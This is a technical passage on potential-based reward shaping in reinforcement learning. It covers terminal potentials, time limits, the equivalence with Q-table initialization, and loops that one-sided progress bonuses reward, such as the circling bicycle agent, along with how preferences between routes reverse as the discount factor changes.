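Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the task. A short argument shows why this holds for tasks without randomness.

Take a task in which all the original rewards are zero. Every policy then ties, so every policy is optimal. For an added reward F to preserve this, every action in a state must still have the same value. Call that value V(s). The recursion for values then gives

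F(s, s′) + γV(s′) = V(s)

Rearranging gives F(s, s′) = V(s) − γV(s′), which is the potential-based form with Φ = −V. A terminal state brings no further reward, so V and Φ are both zero there. An added reward that works for every possible task reward must work for this one, so it must be potential-based.

The argument requires shaping to be safe under every original reward. In a single known task, many other shaping rewards are also harmless. For example, a bonus of 0.2 on step 4 of the roundabout route is not potential-based, yet the direct route stays ahead by 0.105. Bahrpeyma warns against reading the theorem as claiming that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The break-even calculations in the previous section show when a particular bonus is safe for particular routes, while potential-based shaping is safe without knowing the routes.

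The original proof of the converse assumed that the designer knows nothing about how the world moves, so any action might lead from any state to any other. Most designers know more than that. In a maze, for example, they may not know where the walls are, but they know the agent cannot jump across the map. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, showed that such knowledge usually doesn't widen the choice of safe shaping rewards. They need only what they call distinguishing actions, meaning that whenever a state might lead to either of two others, two different actions could lead to them, one for each. Under that condition, and with γ below 1, potential-based shaping with bounded potentials is still the only added reward that preserves optimal policies for every possible task reward and every set of movement rules consistent with what the designer knows.

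Their paper also gives a way to test whether a reward written without a potential in mind is potential-based. Potential-based shaping gives all two-step paths with the same start and end states the same discounted sum, γ²Φ(end) − Φ(start). A repeatable bonus of 0.2 for entering one cell fails this test, because stepping onto that cell and back earns 0.2, while stepping onto another neighbor and back earns nothing. In an endless task where one step can undo any move, a reward that passes the test for all such pairs of paths is potential-based.

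The requirement that potentials be bounded matters in large or infinite worlds. Jenner and colleagues use a number line on which the agent starts at 0 and moves outwards forever, either left or right. Suppose there are no task rewards, so the two directions tie. Let Φ be 1 at the start, 0 everywhere on the left, and γ⁻ᵏ at distance k on the right. Going left gives a shaping reward of −1 on the first step and 0 afterwards. Going right gives 0 at every step, because the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, and γᴺΦ(s_N) stays at 1 forever. With shaping, the return for going right is therefore 1 higher than the return for going left.

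### A potential at the goal brings length back in

When runs end at a goal with a non-zero potential Φ(G), the leftover term γᴺΦ(G) depends on how many steps the agent took. A route of n steps has the shaped return

γⁿ⁻¹(R + γΦ(G)) − Φ(s₀)

The effect is the same as changing the reward for arrival from R to R + γΦ(G). All route lengths tie when this is zero, that is, when

Φ(G) = −R/γ

which is −1.11 in the two-route example. Below that, longer routes win and never arriving is best. The table takes Φ(s₀) as zero.

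| Φ(G) | Direct route | Roundabout route | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.385 | 0.909 | 0.476 |
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.478 | 0.251 |
| −1 | 0.073 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| −1.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.583 | −0.383 | −0.201 |

A positive potential at the goal widens the gap here and moves every break-even point that depends on the goal reward. With Φ(G) = 1, for example, the bonus on step 4 that makes the routes tie rises from 0.344 to 0.653.

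The constant step reward discussed earlier fails in the same way. Suppose the potential is −1.11 in every state, including the goal. The agent then earns (γ − 1) × (−1.11) = 0.111 per step, which is the break-even reward when the agent also receives the step reward on arrival. A reward of c per step is therefore potential-based shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ), wrongly applied to the goal as well. Setting the goal's potential to zero corrects this, and the agent then receives c/(1 − γ) on the arrival step instead of c. With c = 0.2, this arrival reward is 2. The direct route is then worth 2.729, the roundabout route 2.478 and never arriving 2, which restores the original order.

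With several terminal states, a wrong potential can also make the agent choose the wrong one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each one step from a state with potential zero. One goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, they are worth 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. These values are equal at γ = 10/99, or about 0.101, and for any larger γ the agent prefers the goal that gives no reward. At γ = 0.9, for example, that goal is worth 900 and the other is worth 109.

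A potential based on distance can do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the risky shortcut fails by ending in a pit close to the goal, and the designer has left the pit's potential at 0.5. The shortcut fails 34.4% of the time, on step 4, so its shaped return gains 0.344 × 0.656 × 0.5 = 0.113. The shortcut tied with the safe route before shaping, but now beats it because the agent gets credit for failing near the goal.

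Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, and this paper explains why that isn't enough. The sum then stops one state sooner and leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}), so the potential of the state just before the goal causes the same problem. Keeping the shaping reward on the final step, and computing it with a potential of zero for the terminal state, fixes this. The final shaping reward then cancels any gain from a rise in potential along the route.

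The paper also finds that equal non-zero potentials at all goals do no harm, but its derivation assumes γ = 1, where every finished run gains the same constant. With discounting, that constant is discounted more the later the agent arrives, so a single goal with a potential of −1.11 can give routes of every length the same return.

When terminal states have zero potential and all other states have negative potential, any step that ends the run earns −Φ(s) in shaping, which is positive, whether it leads to the goal or to disaster. In a navigation task with lava, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* calculates that stepping into lava halfway along the path earns about 0.5 in shaping, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole run, the shaping adds up to the same amount for a death as for a success, so lava is never the better choice. An agent that has not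 yet learned this may still be drawn to the immediate reward.

Raising all the non-terminal potentials by 1 removes this attraction and gives standing still a small penalty. Shaping then also penalizes the last step into the goal, which weakens the signal that the agent has succeeded.

### What to do at a time limit

Grześ applies the rule to every state in which a run stops, including when the agent runs out of time. A state keeps its ordinary potential in runs that pass through it. With this rule, shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to every run's return, whether or not the run finished.

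*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* instead keeps the ordinary potential at the time limit, so a small leftover remains. At γ = 0.99 and 324 steps, the leftover is at most 0.04 times the largest potential, so the gap between two policies can change by at most about 0.08 if no potential exceeds 1 in absolute value. At γ = 0.999 with the same limit, however, the leftover could reach 0.72 times the largest potential.

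The right potential for the last state depends on what the time limit means. If the task ends when time runs out, the last state is terminal and its potential should be zero. If the limit only interrupts training, many algorithms add the agent's estimate of what it would have earned by continuing. In the shaped task, a correct estimate is V(s_N) − Φ(s_N). After discounting by γᴺ, the second term cancels the leftover γᴺΦ(s_N), so the designer should keep the ordinary potential. Setting it to zero would leave the estimate's second term uncancelled, introducing the error that the zero-potential rule is meant to prevent.

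### Shaping as a set of initial guesses

Potential-based shaping does not change the ranking of strategies, so any benefit must come from how the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) shows that, for agents that keep a table of estimated action values, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting the table at better values.

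The proof compares two agents that use Q-learning, a standard algorithm. After each step, Q-learning moves the table entry Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The difference between that target and the current entry is the error. One agent starts with a table Q₀ and receives shaping rewards. The other starts with Q₀ + Φ and receives none. On its first update, the shaped agent's error is

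r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a)

and the other agent's error is

r + γ max(Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)) − (Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s))

These are equal, so both agents change their tables by the same amount, and the two tables still differ by exactly Φ. The same argument applies to every later step of training.

In the two-route example with Φ = V*, suppose each update removes half the error. The shaped agent starts with an estimate of 0 for both first moves, and trying the detour once lowers the detour's estimate to −0.125. The agent that starts with Φ in its table has an estimate of 0.729 for both moves, and one try lowers the detour's estimate to 0.604. Both agents now prefer the direct route. An agent with neither shaping nor initial values from Φ would still have an estimate of 0 for both, because it has not yet received a reward.

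The two agents also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between action values in a state. This covers agents that always take the action with the highest estimate, agents that sometimes take a random action instead, and agents that use softmax, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. For tasks with a manageable number of states, Wiewiora therefore recommends initializing the table of action values with the potential instead of changing the rewards.

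The equivalence helps explain why terminal states are special. Learning corrects a bad initial value for an ordinary state because the agent acts there and sees what follows. The agent takes no action in a terminal state, so learning never corrects a wrong value there. A potential of −1.11 at the goal therefore acts like a value estimate permanently fixed at −1.11.

A poor potential can therefore also slow learning, even though it cannot change the optimal policy. Wiewiora cites earlier results for tasks where the agent has to find a goal in an environment without randomness. If the initial values are too low, the time to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With values that are too high, it grows only polynomially, because the agent keeps trying actions whose estimated values have not yet dropped.

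Bahrpeyma advises against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, because a network has no table entries to set one by one and training on one state changes its estimates for others. Some of it carries over to actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values. If the critic's estimate is exactly Φ lower with shaping than without it, the errors that drive learning are the same in both cases. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that this requires zero potentials at terminal states, rewards that the software does not rescale, and correct handling of time limits.

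### Preserving optimal policies without a potential

A fixed potential suits a designer who can estimate how good each state is. Exploration bonuses, which reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are harder to fit into this form because they depend on the agent's whole history and fade as it learns. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that converting such bonuses into potential-based form works badly in long, exploration-heavy tasks.

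One conversion gives the agent its bonuses during a run and subtracts them all on the last step. As with the waypoint bonus, the amount subtracted grows by a factor of 1/γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the amount subtracted for a first-step bonus in a 1,000-step run is about 23,000 times the bonus. Forbes and colleagues tried this in Montezuma's Revenge, the game with the key and the locked door, and the agent never scored a point. Another conversion subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. It worked best with a delay of one step, but still did significantly worse than the unconverted bonus. A method that gradually reduces the bonus to zero did well at first, then declined sharply as the bonus neared zero halfway through training.

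ADOPS, an alternative to potential-based shaping, keeps the bonus and corrects it only when it would change which actions are best. The agent maintains separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. If an action is worse than the agent's current policy under the task reward, but the bonus would make it look at least as good, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is slightly worse again. If an action is at least as good under the task reward, but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. The total bonus an agent collects can therefore depend on its actions, which potential-based shaping rules out.

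The two-route example shows how ADOPS differs from potential-based shaping. Suppose the roundabout route has a bonus of 0.5 on step 4. The bonus is worth 0.364 at the start, which exceeds the original value gap of 0.251 by 0.114, so the roundabout route would become optimal. With exact value estimates, ADOPS subtracts 0.114 plus a tiny amount ε from the agent's reward for entering the detour, which leaves the direct route better by only ε. With a bonus of 0.2, no correction is necessary, and the gap shrinks to 0.105. The optimal policy stays the same in both cases, but potential-based shaping would also have kept the gap at 0.251. That matters to a designer who wants the agent to learn the preference reliably, and not just to have it hold in theory.

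The proof also assumes that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would give a clearly preferable one. Forbes and colleagues consider this reasonable for any competent algorithm. In practice, the corrections depend on learned value estimates, which are poor early in training, so Forbes and colleagues also tested a version that phases the corrections in gradually. In Montezuma's Revenge, all versions scored higher than the earlier methods that preserve optimal policies. The gradual version also beat the plain exploration bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each).

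These experiments tested conversions of a changing exploration bonus, not a fixed potential that a designer sets by hand, such as the distance to the goal. With that kind of fixed potential, the deduction at the end of a long run is not large, because it never exceeds the potential of the last state before the goal.

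## Rewards for progress and how they pay for detours and loops

Designers who want to reward progress often leave γ out of the shaping formula. They pay the agent Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the plain change in potential, while the learning algorithm still discounts the return. Rearranging the split of the shaping reward from the previous section gives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

A reward for progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), can be written as [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′), where Φ is the potential, s and s′ are the states before and after a step, and γ is the discount factor. The bracketed term is potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of strategies. The other term rewards the agent for being where the potential is high. At γ = 0.9, it adds a tenth of the potential to the reward on every step.

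The extra reward per step is easy to overlook because an agent that stands still receives Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0. Exact shaping would subtract (1 − γ)Φ(s) for the same step, and leaving out γ removes that penalty.

Any other mismatch between the γ in the shaping formula and the learner's γ has a similar effect. If a designer lowers the learner's γ from 0.99 to 0.9 but forgets to update the shaping code, the shaping reward adds an extra 0.09Φ(s′) at every step. Generated code can have the same fault. Wang and colleagues note that the rewards their language models wrote do not enforce the discount correction, so they carry no guarantee.

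When the return is undiscounted, the correct shaping reward is the plain difference in potential. *TACO* (2026), a method for training language models to use tools, checks whether the model would answer correctly before and after a tool call and rewards the difference. Because γ is 1, this reward has exactly the potential-based form. The paper uses the theorem to argue for this form, but not as a guarantee, partly because training normalizes rewards across groups of runs.

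### Early gains count for more

At γ = 1, all routes with the same start and end collect the same total progress reward. Below 1, the timing of gains and losses matters. Suppose the start of the two-route example has potential 0, the goal has potential 1, and the routes run as follows:

| Step | Direct: gain | Direct: Φ after step | Roundabout: gain | Roundabout: Φ after step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
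| 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 (goal) | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | – | – | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 6 | – | – | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | – | – | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.5 | 1 (goal) |

Both routes gain 1 in total, but at γ = 0.9 the direct route's progress is worth 0.720 and the roundabout route's is worth 0.785. The direct route's loss comes on step 1, at full weight, while the roundabout route's losses come on steps 5 and 6, at weights of 0.656 and 0.590.

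Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, derive an identity that makes the comparison easier to see. In a run that never ends, the discounted progress reward equals

(1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …] − Φ(s₀)

The same formula covers a run that ends if every term after arrival uses the goal's potential. The agent therefore does best by reaching a high potential early and keeping it. In the table, the roundabout route has the higher potential after steps 1 to 3, by a total of 2, and the direct route has the higher potential after steps 4 to 7, also by a total of 2. Discounting gives the earlier lead more weight, so the progress reward alone favors the roundabout route at every γ below 1.

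The goal reward favors the direct route by 0.251. If the designer multiplies the progress reward by a weight w, the two routes tie when

0.729 + 0.720w = 0.478 + 0.785w

which gives w = 3.81 before rounding. At a weight of 1, the direct route is ahead by 0.185. At a weight of 5, the roundabout route is ahead by 0.079. The break-even weight depends strongly on γ:

| γ | Direct route's progress | Roundabout route's progress | Break-even weight |
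|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.476 | 0.686 | 1.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.720 | 0.785 | 3.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.873 | 8.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.970 | 0.971 | 47 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Tie at every weight |

Raising γ helps this much only because the two leads are the same size. For γ close to 1, the direct route earns about 4(1 − γ) more goal reward, because the roundabout route takes four extra steps. The roundabout route's advantage in progress reward is about (1 − γ) times its net lead. If that net lead were 1 instead of 0, the break-even weight would stay near 4 however close γ came to 1.

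Correcting only half of the formula can make matters worse. A designer might set the goal's potential to zero, as exact shaping requires, but still leave out γ. The earlier goal potential of 1 rewarded early arrival, which offset much of the extra reward that longer routes collect when γ is missing. Without that offset, the break-even weight at γ = 0.9 drops from 3.81 to 0.79, so the roundabout route has the higher return even at a weight of 1.

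### How a wall produces such a pattern

Gains and losses like these arise when the designer measures distance in a straight line and a wall stands between the agent and the goal. Suppose the goal is three cells away, behind a wall that ends four cells to the side. As the agent walks to the end of the wall, its straight-line distance to the goal rises from 3 to 5 cells. Each of those four steps counts as lost progress, although the shortest route requires them.

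The numbers in the two-route example are a simplified version of this. The direct route first leads away from the goal to a nearby opening. The roundabout route heads towards the goal at once, follows the wall without getting closer, then leads away from the goal to get round the far end.

*Visual processing in context of reinforcement learning* (2022) recommends measuring distance by the number of actions the agent still needs, which a shortest-path search can find if there is a map. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, divided by 4. The direct route then gains 0.25 on each step. If the first step commits the agent to the detour, the roundabout route loses 0.75 on it, because the number of steps left rises from four to seven, and gains 0.25 on each later step. At γ = 0.9, the discounted progress rewards total 0.860 on the direct route and 0.424 on the roundabout one,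 so no positive weight on them can make the routes tie.

This holds for any shortest route in an environment without randomness, provided the potential is minus the exact number of steps left. No other route can be closer to the goal after the same number of steps, so by the identity above, none can have a higher discounted progress reward. A designer who knows the exact number of steps left can therefore omit γ from the formula without making a detour more rewarding than the shortest route, but a designer who uses straight-line distance has to include it.

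*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* cites an experiment on drones flying at 9 meters per second. None of the flights succeeded when the reward used straight-line distance, and 43.75% succeeded when it used shortest-path distance. But most studies of this kind with trained agents, including that one, did not use the exact shaping formula, so their results alone can't separate the harm done by the distance measure from the harm done by the form of the reward.

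### Stopping just short of the goal

The missing γ can also make it worthwhile to stop before the task is done. Suppose a robot holds a part just above its socket, at a potential of 0.9. If it tries to insert the part, it succeeds with probability p. Success raises the potential to 1 and earns the goal reward of 1. If it fails, it drops the part, the potential falls to 0 and the run ends.

Under the plain progress reward, holding still forever is worth 0. Trying is worth

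p(1 + 0.1) − 0.9(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9

so the robot should try only if p is above 0.45. The task reward alone says it should try at any p above zero, because holding still never earns anything. Exact shaping agrees. It charges the waiting robot 0.9 in total over an endless run, and with zero potential at both endings trying is worth p − 0.9.

Tan and colleagues call this problem a "semantic trap" and tested their remedy on real robots. They trained a vision-language model to estimate task progress from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1, and used the estimate as the potential. With exact, policy-invariant shaping, the robots succeeded 85.0% of the time on average across three tasks. When the team removed it, success fell to 41.3%, and the robots stalled in states that were nearly good enough. The stalling fits the calculation, although an error in the estimated progress could also make a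 nearly finished state look better than it is.

### Bonuses for approach without a charge for retreat

The progress reward at least takes back what it paid when the agent retreats. Some designers drop that part too and pay only for approach:

F(s, s′) = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

An agent that goes around a loop returns to the potential it started from, so its total gains in potential equal its total losses. The one-sided bonus rewards the gains but does not penalize the losses. On each lap, the agent therefore earns half the sum of the absolute changes in potential, which is positive unless the potential is constant around the loop.

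To value an endless loop, let v be the discounted value of one lap and L its length in steps. After a lap, the agent is back where it began, with the same future ahead of it but L steps later. The value V of looping forever therefore satisfies V = v + γᴸV, so

V = v/(1 − γᴸ)

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* applies this to a grid where the agent has to turn before it can move in a new direction. Going back and forth between two neighboring cells takes six actions: a step forward, two turns, a step back and two more turns. The potential is minus the straight-line distance divided by its value at the start, about 8.5 cells, so a step straight towards the goal gains 0.118. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth

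0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0

An agent six cells from the goal, facing it with nothing in the way, earns 0.69 in discounted bonuses by walking there and at most 0.95 for arriving, for a total of at most 1.64. Looping earns more, and none of the 20 agents trained with this bonus in the paper learned the task.

The same loop has very different effects under the three kinds of shaping reward. The table gives the discounted shaping reward from that cell, without the task reward:

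| Shaping reward | One lap | Looping forever | Standing still forever | Walking to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided bonus | 0.118 | 2.01 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Plain progress, no γ | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Potential-based | 0.041 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The plain progress reward gives this loop a slightly positive discounted return because the gain comes three steps before the loss. But by the identity above, no loop can earn more than the difference between the highest potential and the potential at the start, however often the agent repeats it.

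Under potential-based shaping, a lap can earn a positive amount, at most about 0.06 for this kind of loop. Wiewiora writes that no cycle yields a net benefit. Bahrpeyma says more precisely that single steps in a loop may earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping. This is because looping forever earns 0.71 in shaping (last row), the same as anything else the agent could do from that cell, so only the task reward separates the options.

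In the two-route example with the wall, the one-sided bonus helps the direct route against the detour because it cancels the loss on step 1. With a weight of 1 and γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 1.949 and the detour 1.575. But if the agent can undo its first step, it can enter the detour for a bonus of 0.5, step back without penalty and repeat. This loop is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81) = 2.632. A designer who compared only the two routes would see the direct one comfortably ahead and miss the loop, which is worth more than either.

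A fixed bonus for reaching a waypoint creates the same problem if the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose the waypoint is on step 4 of the roundabout route and the agent can step off it and back on in two steps. Starting from the beginning, endless collection is worth γ³B/(1 − γ²), while the direct route is worth γ³. They tie at

B = 1 − γ²

or 0.19 at γ = 0.9. The break-even bonus was 0.344 when the agent could collect it only once. A bonus of 0.2 is therefore safe as a one-off, but if it is repeatable, looping is worth 0.767 and the direct route 0.729. At γ = 0.99, the limit for a repeatable bonus is only 0.02.

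One remedy is to give a bonus only when the agent gets closer to the goal than it has been before in that run. The state then has to include the closest distance so far. This caps the total bonus, so the agent can't keep collecting bonuses by looping forever, but a detour can still earn more bonus than the direct route. In the wall example, the bonuses are worth 0.770 on the direct route and 0.845 on the roundabout one, and the two routes have equal returns at a bonus weight of 3.34.

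### The bicycle that went in circles

The best-known case of a rewarded loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). Randløv and Alstrøm used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm related to Q-learning, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they report that they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters, and they observed that the reward function "actually rewarded" this.

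Suppose the agent gets a bonus proportional to the distance the bicycle gains toward a faraway goal. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 20 meters brings the bicycle 40 meters closer to the goal and then takes it 40 meters back. If the goal is 1,000 meters away, 25 laps earn roughly as much in undiscounted bonuses as riding all the way there, and the agent can earn more by continuing to circle.

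Riding straight still earns about three times as much reward per meter as circling. With enough discounting, riding straight towards a distant goal would be better, so the circles were not necessarily optimal. But an agent that can barely balance may not be able to hold a straight line. Circling gave it a steady reward, and nothing in the reward function discouraged it.

The reward had no penalty for riding away to match the bonus for riding closer. Klassen illustrates this with a row of states leading to a goal, with no discounting. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every step that doesn't reach it gives −1. Adding 3 for each step towards the goal makes a step forward give 2, while a step back still gives −1, so an agent can go back and forth forever and gain 1 per round trip. Klassen fixes this with a potential that rises by 3 per state towards the goal, which makes a step back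 give −4 and a round trip total −2, the same as without shaping.

With discounting, the unrepaired bonus would be harmless if the discount factor were low enough. At γ = 0.99, taking three steps forward from the first state and then stepping into the goal is worth about 103, while looping forever is worth about 51. The two are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.995, so if a designer tested the reward at 0.99 and then raised γ to 0.999, looping forever would be worth more than reaching the goal.

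### Loops in rewards that people give

A loop can also earn reward without a bonus for approaching the goal. In Murphy's example, a soccer agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied agents rewarded by human trainers, who press keys to signal approval or disapproval. Of 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total. With that bias, some loop is likely to earn a positive sum per lap, which Knox and Stone call the "positive circuits" problem.

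At γ = 1, repeating a loop with positive net reward forever gives an infinite return, so no finite goal reward can make reaching the goal optimal. At γ = 0.99, a loop that averages a reward of 0.5 per step still has a return of about 50.

Knox and Stone modeled the rewards that each of 19 trainers had given in mountain car, a task where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They then trained new agents on each model at different discount factors. At γ = 1, agents trained on any of the 19 models performed as badly as possible, never reaching the top within the 400-step limit. At γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of the models. The researchers watched agents learning from five of the models at γ = 1 and saw each one going in circuits. The agents also collected more predicted reward as they performed worse, which is what would happen if each circuit added to their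 total reward. However, the trainers had been teaching an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they might have rewarded a more far-sighted agent differently.

They proposed setting γ to 0 for human reward in tasks of this kind. That can work when the trainer judges each action, because the agent can then choose what to do from the immediate reward alone. It doesn't work in the two-route example, where a γ of 0 removes the loop's future reward but also makes the goal worth nothing from the starting state.

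## How to find ties that discounting conceals

The value gap between two strategies changes with γ, but an agent trains at one value of γ. A designer who calculates the gap only at that value can miss a tie or a reversal at another. For example, the looping bonus was harmless at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.999 looping had a higher return than reaching the goal.

### What one value of γ can hide

In the two-route example without shaping, the direct route leads by 0.251 at γ = 0.9 only because of discounting, since both routes have an undiscounted return of 1. If someone later sets γ to 1, the routes tie. A small penalty on every step before arrival, the alternative to discounting described earlier, keeps the direct route ahead at every γ above 0, including γ = 1.

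Discounting can also produce a tie between routes whose undiscounted totals differ. With a bonus of 0.344 on step 4 of the roundabout route, the direct route totals 1 and the roundabout route 1.344, yet they tie at γ = 0.9. The direct route is better below 0.9 and the roundabout route is better above it, by 0.295 at γ = 0.99. Suppose a designer trims the bonus to 0.33, which puts the direct route ahead by 0.010 at γ = 0.9, and then raises γ to 0.99 so that the agent can plan further ahead. The change in γ alone puts the roundabout route ahead by 0.282.

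Sometimes the preference is real but too small to notice. Without shaping, the gap between the two routes' values is 0.004 at γ = 0.999. For routes of 100 and 104 steps at γ = 0.9, it is 0.00001. At γ = 0.999, both routes are worth nearly 1 because four extra steps barely reduce the return. In the long task, the direct route is worth about one and a half times as much as the indirect one, but both values are tiny because the goal is so far away.

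Raising γ therefore shrinks the gap in the short task and widens it in the long one. For routes of n and m steps to the same goal, the gap is largest when

γᵐ⁻ⁿ = (n − 1)/(m − 1)

which gives 0.81 for routes of 4 and 8 steps and 0.99 for routes of 100 and 104. At 0.99, the gap in the long task is 0.015, more than a thousand times what it was at 0.9.

To quickly see how far ahead rewards still matter under a given discount factor, Knox suggests calculating how long it takes a reward to fall to 10% of its value. With the 0.1-second steps common in autonomous driving, this takes 2.2 seconds at γ = 0.9, 23 seconds at 0.99 and nearly four minutes at 0.999. At 0.99, a crash a minute from now has almost no effect on the value of the car's next action.

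### Sweeping over γ

To find the ties, the designer writes out the rewards of both strategies step by step and subtracts one list from the other. With a bonus B on step 4, the differences (direct minus roundabout) are 0, 0, 0, 1 − B, 0, 0, 0, −1. Each difference is the coefficient of a power of γ, so the gap is the polynomial

(1 − B)γ³ − γ⁷

The break-even discount factors are the values of γ between 0 and 1 at which the gap in return is zero. Setting the gap to zero and dividing by γ³ gives 1 − B = γ⁴, so the only break-even factor is the fourth root of 1 − B, which is about 0.9 when B is 0.344. Dividing out the common power also helps with long routes. For routes of 100 and 104 steps, the gap is γ⁹⁹(1 − γ⁴), and the factor γ⁹⁹ makes most of the plotted curve nearly zero.

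The next step is to plot the gap against γ, including at γ = 1. The table lists the gap for three versions of the example. In each, the break-even formula given earlier sets the bonus so that the two strategies tie at γ = 0.9.

| γ | No bonus | 0.344 on step 4 | 0.279 on step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.074 | −0.022 |
| 0.8 | 0.302 | 0.126 | 0.079 |
| 0.9 | 0.251 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.159 | −0.136 | −0.106 |
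| 0.99 | 0.038 | −0.295 | −0.238 |
| 0.999 | 0.004 | −0.339 | −0.274 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.344 | −0.279 |

Comparing the sign of the gap near γ = 0 with its sign at γ = 1 can reveal a reversal before any root-finding. For γ close to 0, the gap has the same sign as the first nonzero difference in the list. At γ = 1, it has the same sign as the sum of all the differences. If these two signs are opposite, the preference must reverse somewhere in between. If they agree, it may still reverse twice, as it does with the bonus on step 2.

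When outcomes are random, expected rewards replace the rewards in the list. If the designer cannot write the rewards down, they can record runs of each strategy and recompute each strategy's average return at many values of γ without retraining.

Endless strategies need one more step, because their totals may be infinite. In Knox's two-loop example, the gap (left minus right) is

(1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ²)

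The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so the tie occurs where the numerator is zero, at γ = 0.5. At γ = 1, the designer compares average reward per step, which is 0.5 on the left and 1 on the right, instead of totals.

### How many break-even discount factors there can be

A polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients, taken in order, have sign changes (Descartes' rule of signs). With a bonus below 1 on step 4, the reward differences between the strategies change from positive to negative once, so there is only one break-even discount factor. With a bonus b on step 2, the differences are −b, 1 and −1, which change sign twice, so there can be two ties.

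For b = 0.279, the ties are at γ = 0.555 and γ = 0.9. Below 0.555, the roundabout route is better because its bonus comes before any reward on the direct route. The direct route is better between the two values, and the roundabout route is better again above 0.9 because the delay reduces its return only slightly. Once b exceeds 0.385, the roundabout route is better at every γ. A designer who tested only γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 could not tell these two cases apart, because the roundabout route is better at both values in each case.

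*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar example in which one branch gives a reward of 50, then −50 one step later. These rewards sum to zero, but their discounted return is 50γ(1 − γ), which peaks at 12.5 when γ = 0.5. An agent takes this branch at intermediate values of γ and prefers the alternative when γ is very small or very large.

Two strategies can also tie without changing places. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe an agent that chooses once among three actions:

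| Action | Discounted return | Undiscounted total | Ties with the immediate reward at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 1 | 1 | – |
| Early gain, larger loss | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 | γ = 0.25 and 0.5 |
| Early gain, smaller loss | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 0.889 | γ = 0.75 |

The smaller-loss action has the same discounted return as the immediate reward at a discount factor of exactly 0.75, and a lower return on either side. A sweep in steps of 0.1 would miss this tie, because the gap is 0.004 at both 0.7 and 0.8 and doesn't change sign. To find a tie like this, the designer has to solve for the roots of the gap or use a finer grid wherever the gap is close to zero.

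They also prove that the number of reversals has no general limit. For any even number of discount factors between 0 and 1, they construct a task with two strategies whose ranking reverses at exactly those values. To get reversals at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, one strategy can receive a single reward of 1 on the first step, and the other can receive 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60 on the first five steps. Between 0.2 and 0.8, however, their discounted returns never differ by as much as 0.005. Frequent reversals need large rewards of alternating sign. Few designers would choose these on purpose, but several bonuses and penalties might add up to them.

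In a given environment, two strategies can change places only finitely many times as γ varies. In *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied environments with finitely many states, no randomness and a reward attached to each state. They proved that two strategies with different paths can change places at most 2|S| − 2 times, where |S| is the number of states. With 12 states the limit is 22, and counting sign changes usually gives a much tighter one. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that even with many strategies, the range of γ splits into finitely many segments, each with a policy that is optimal throughout.

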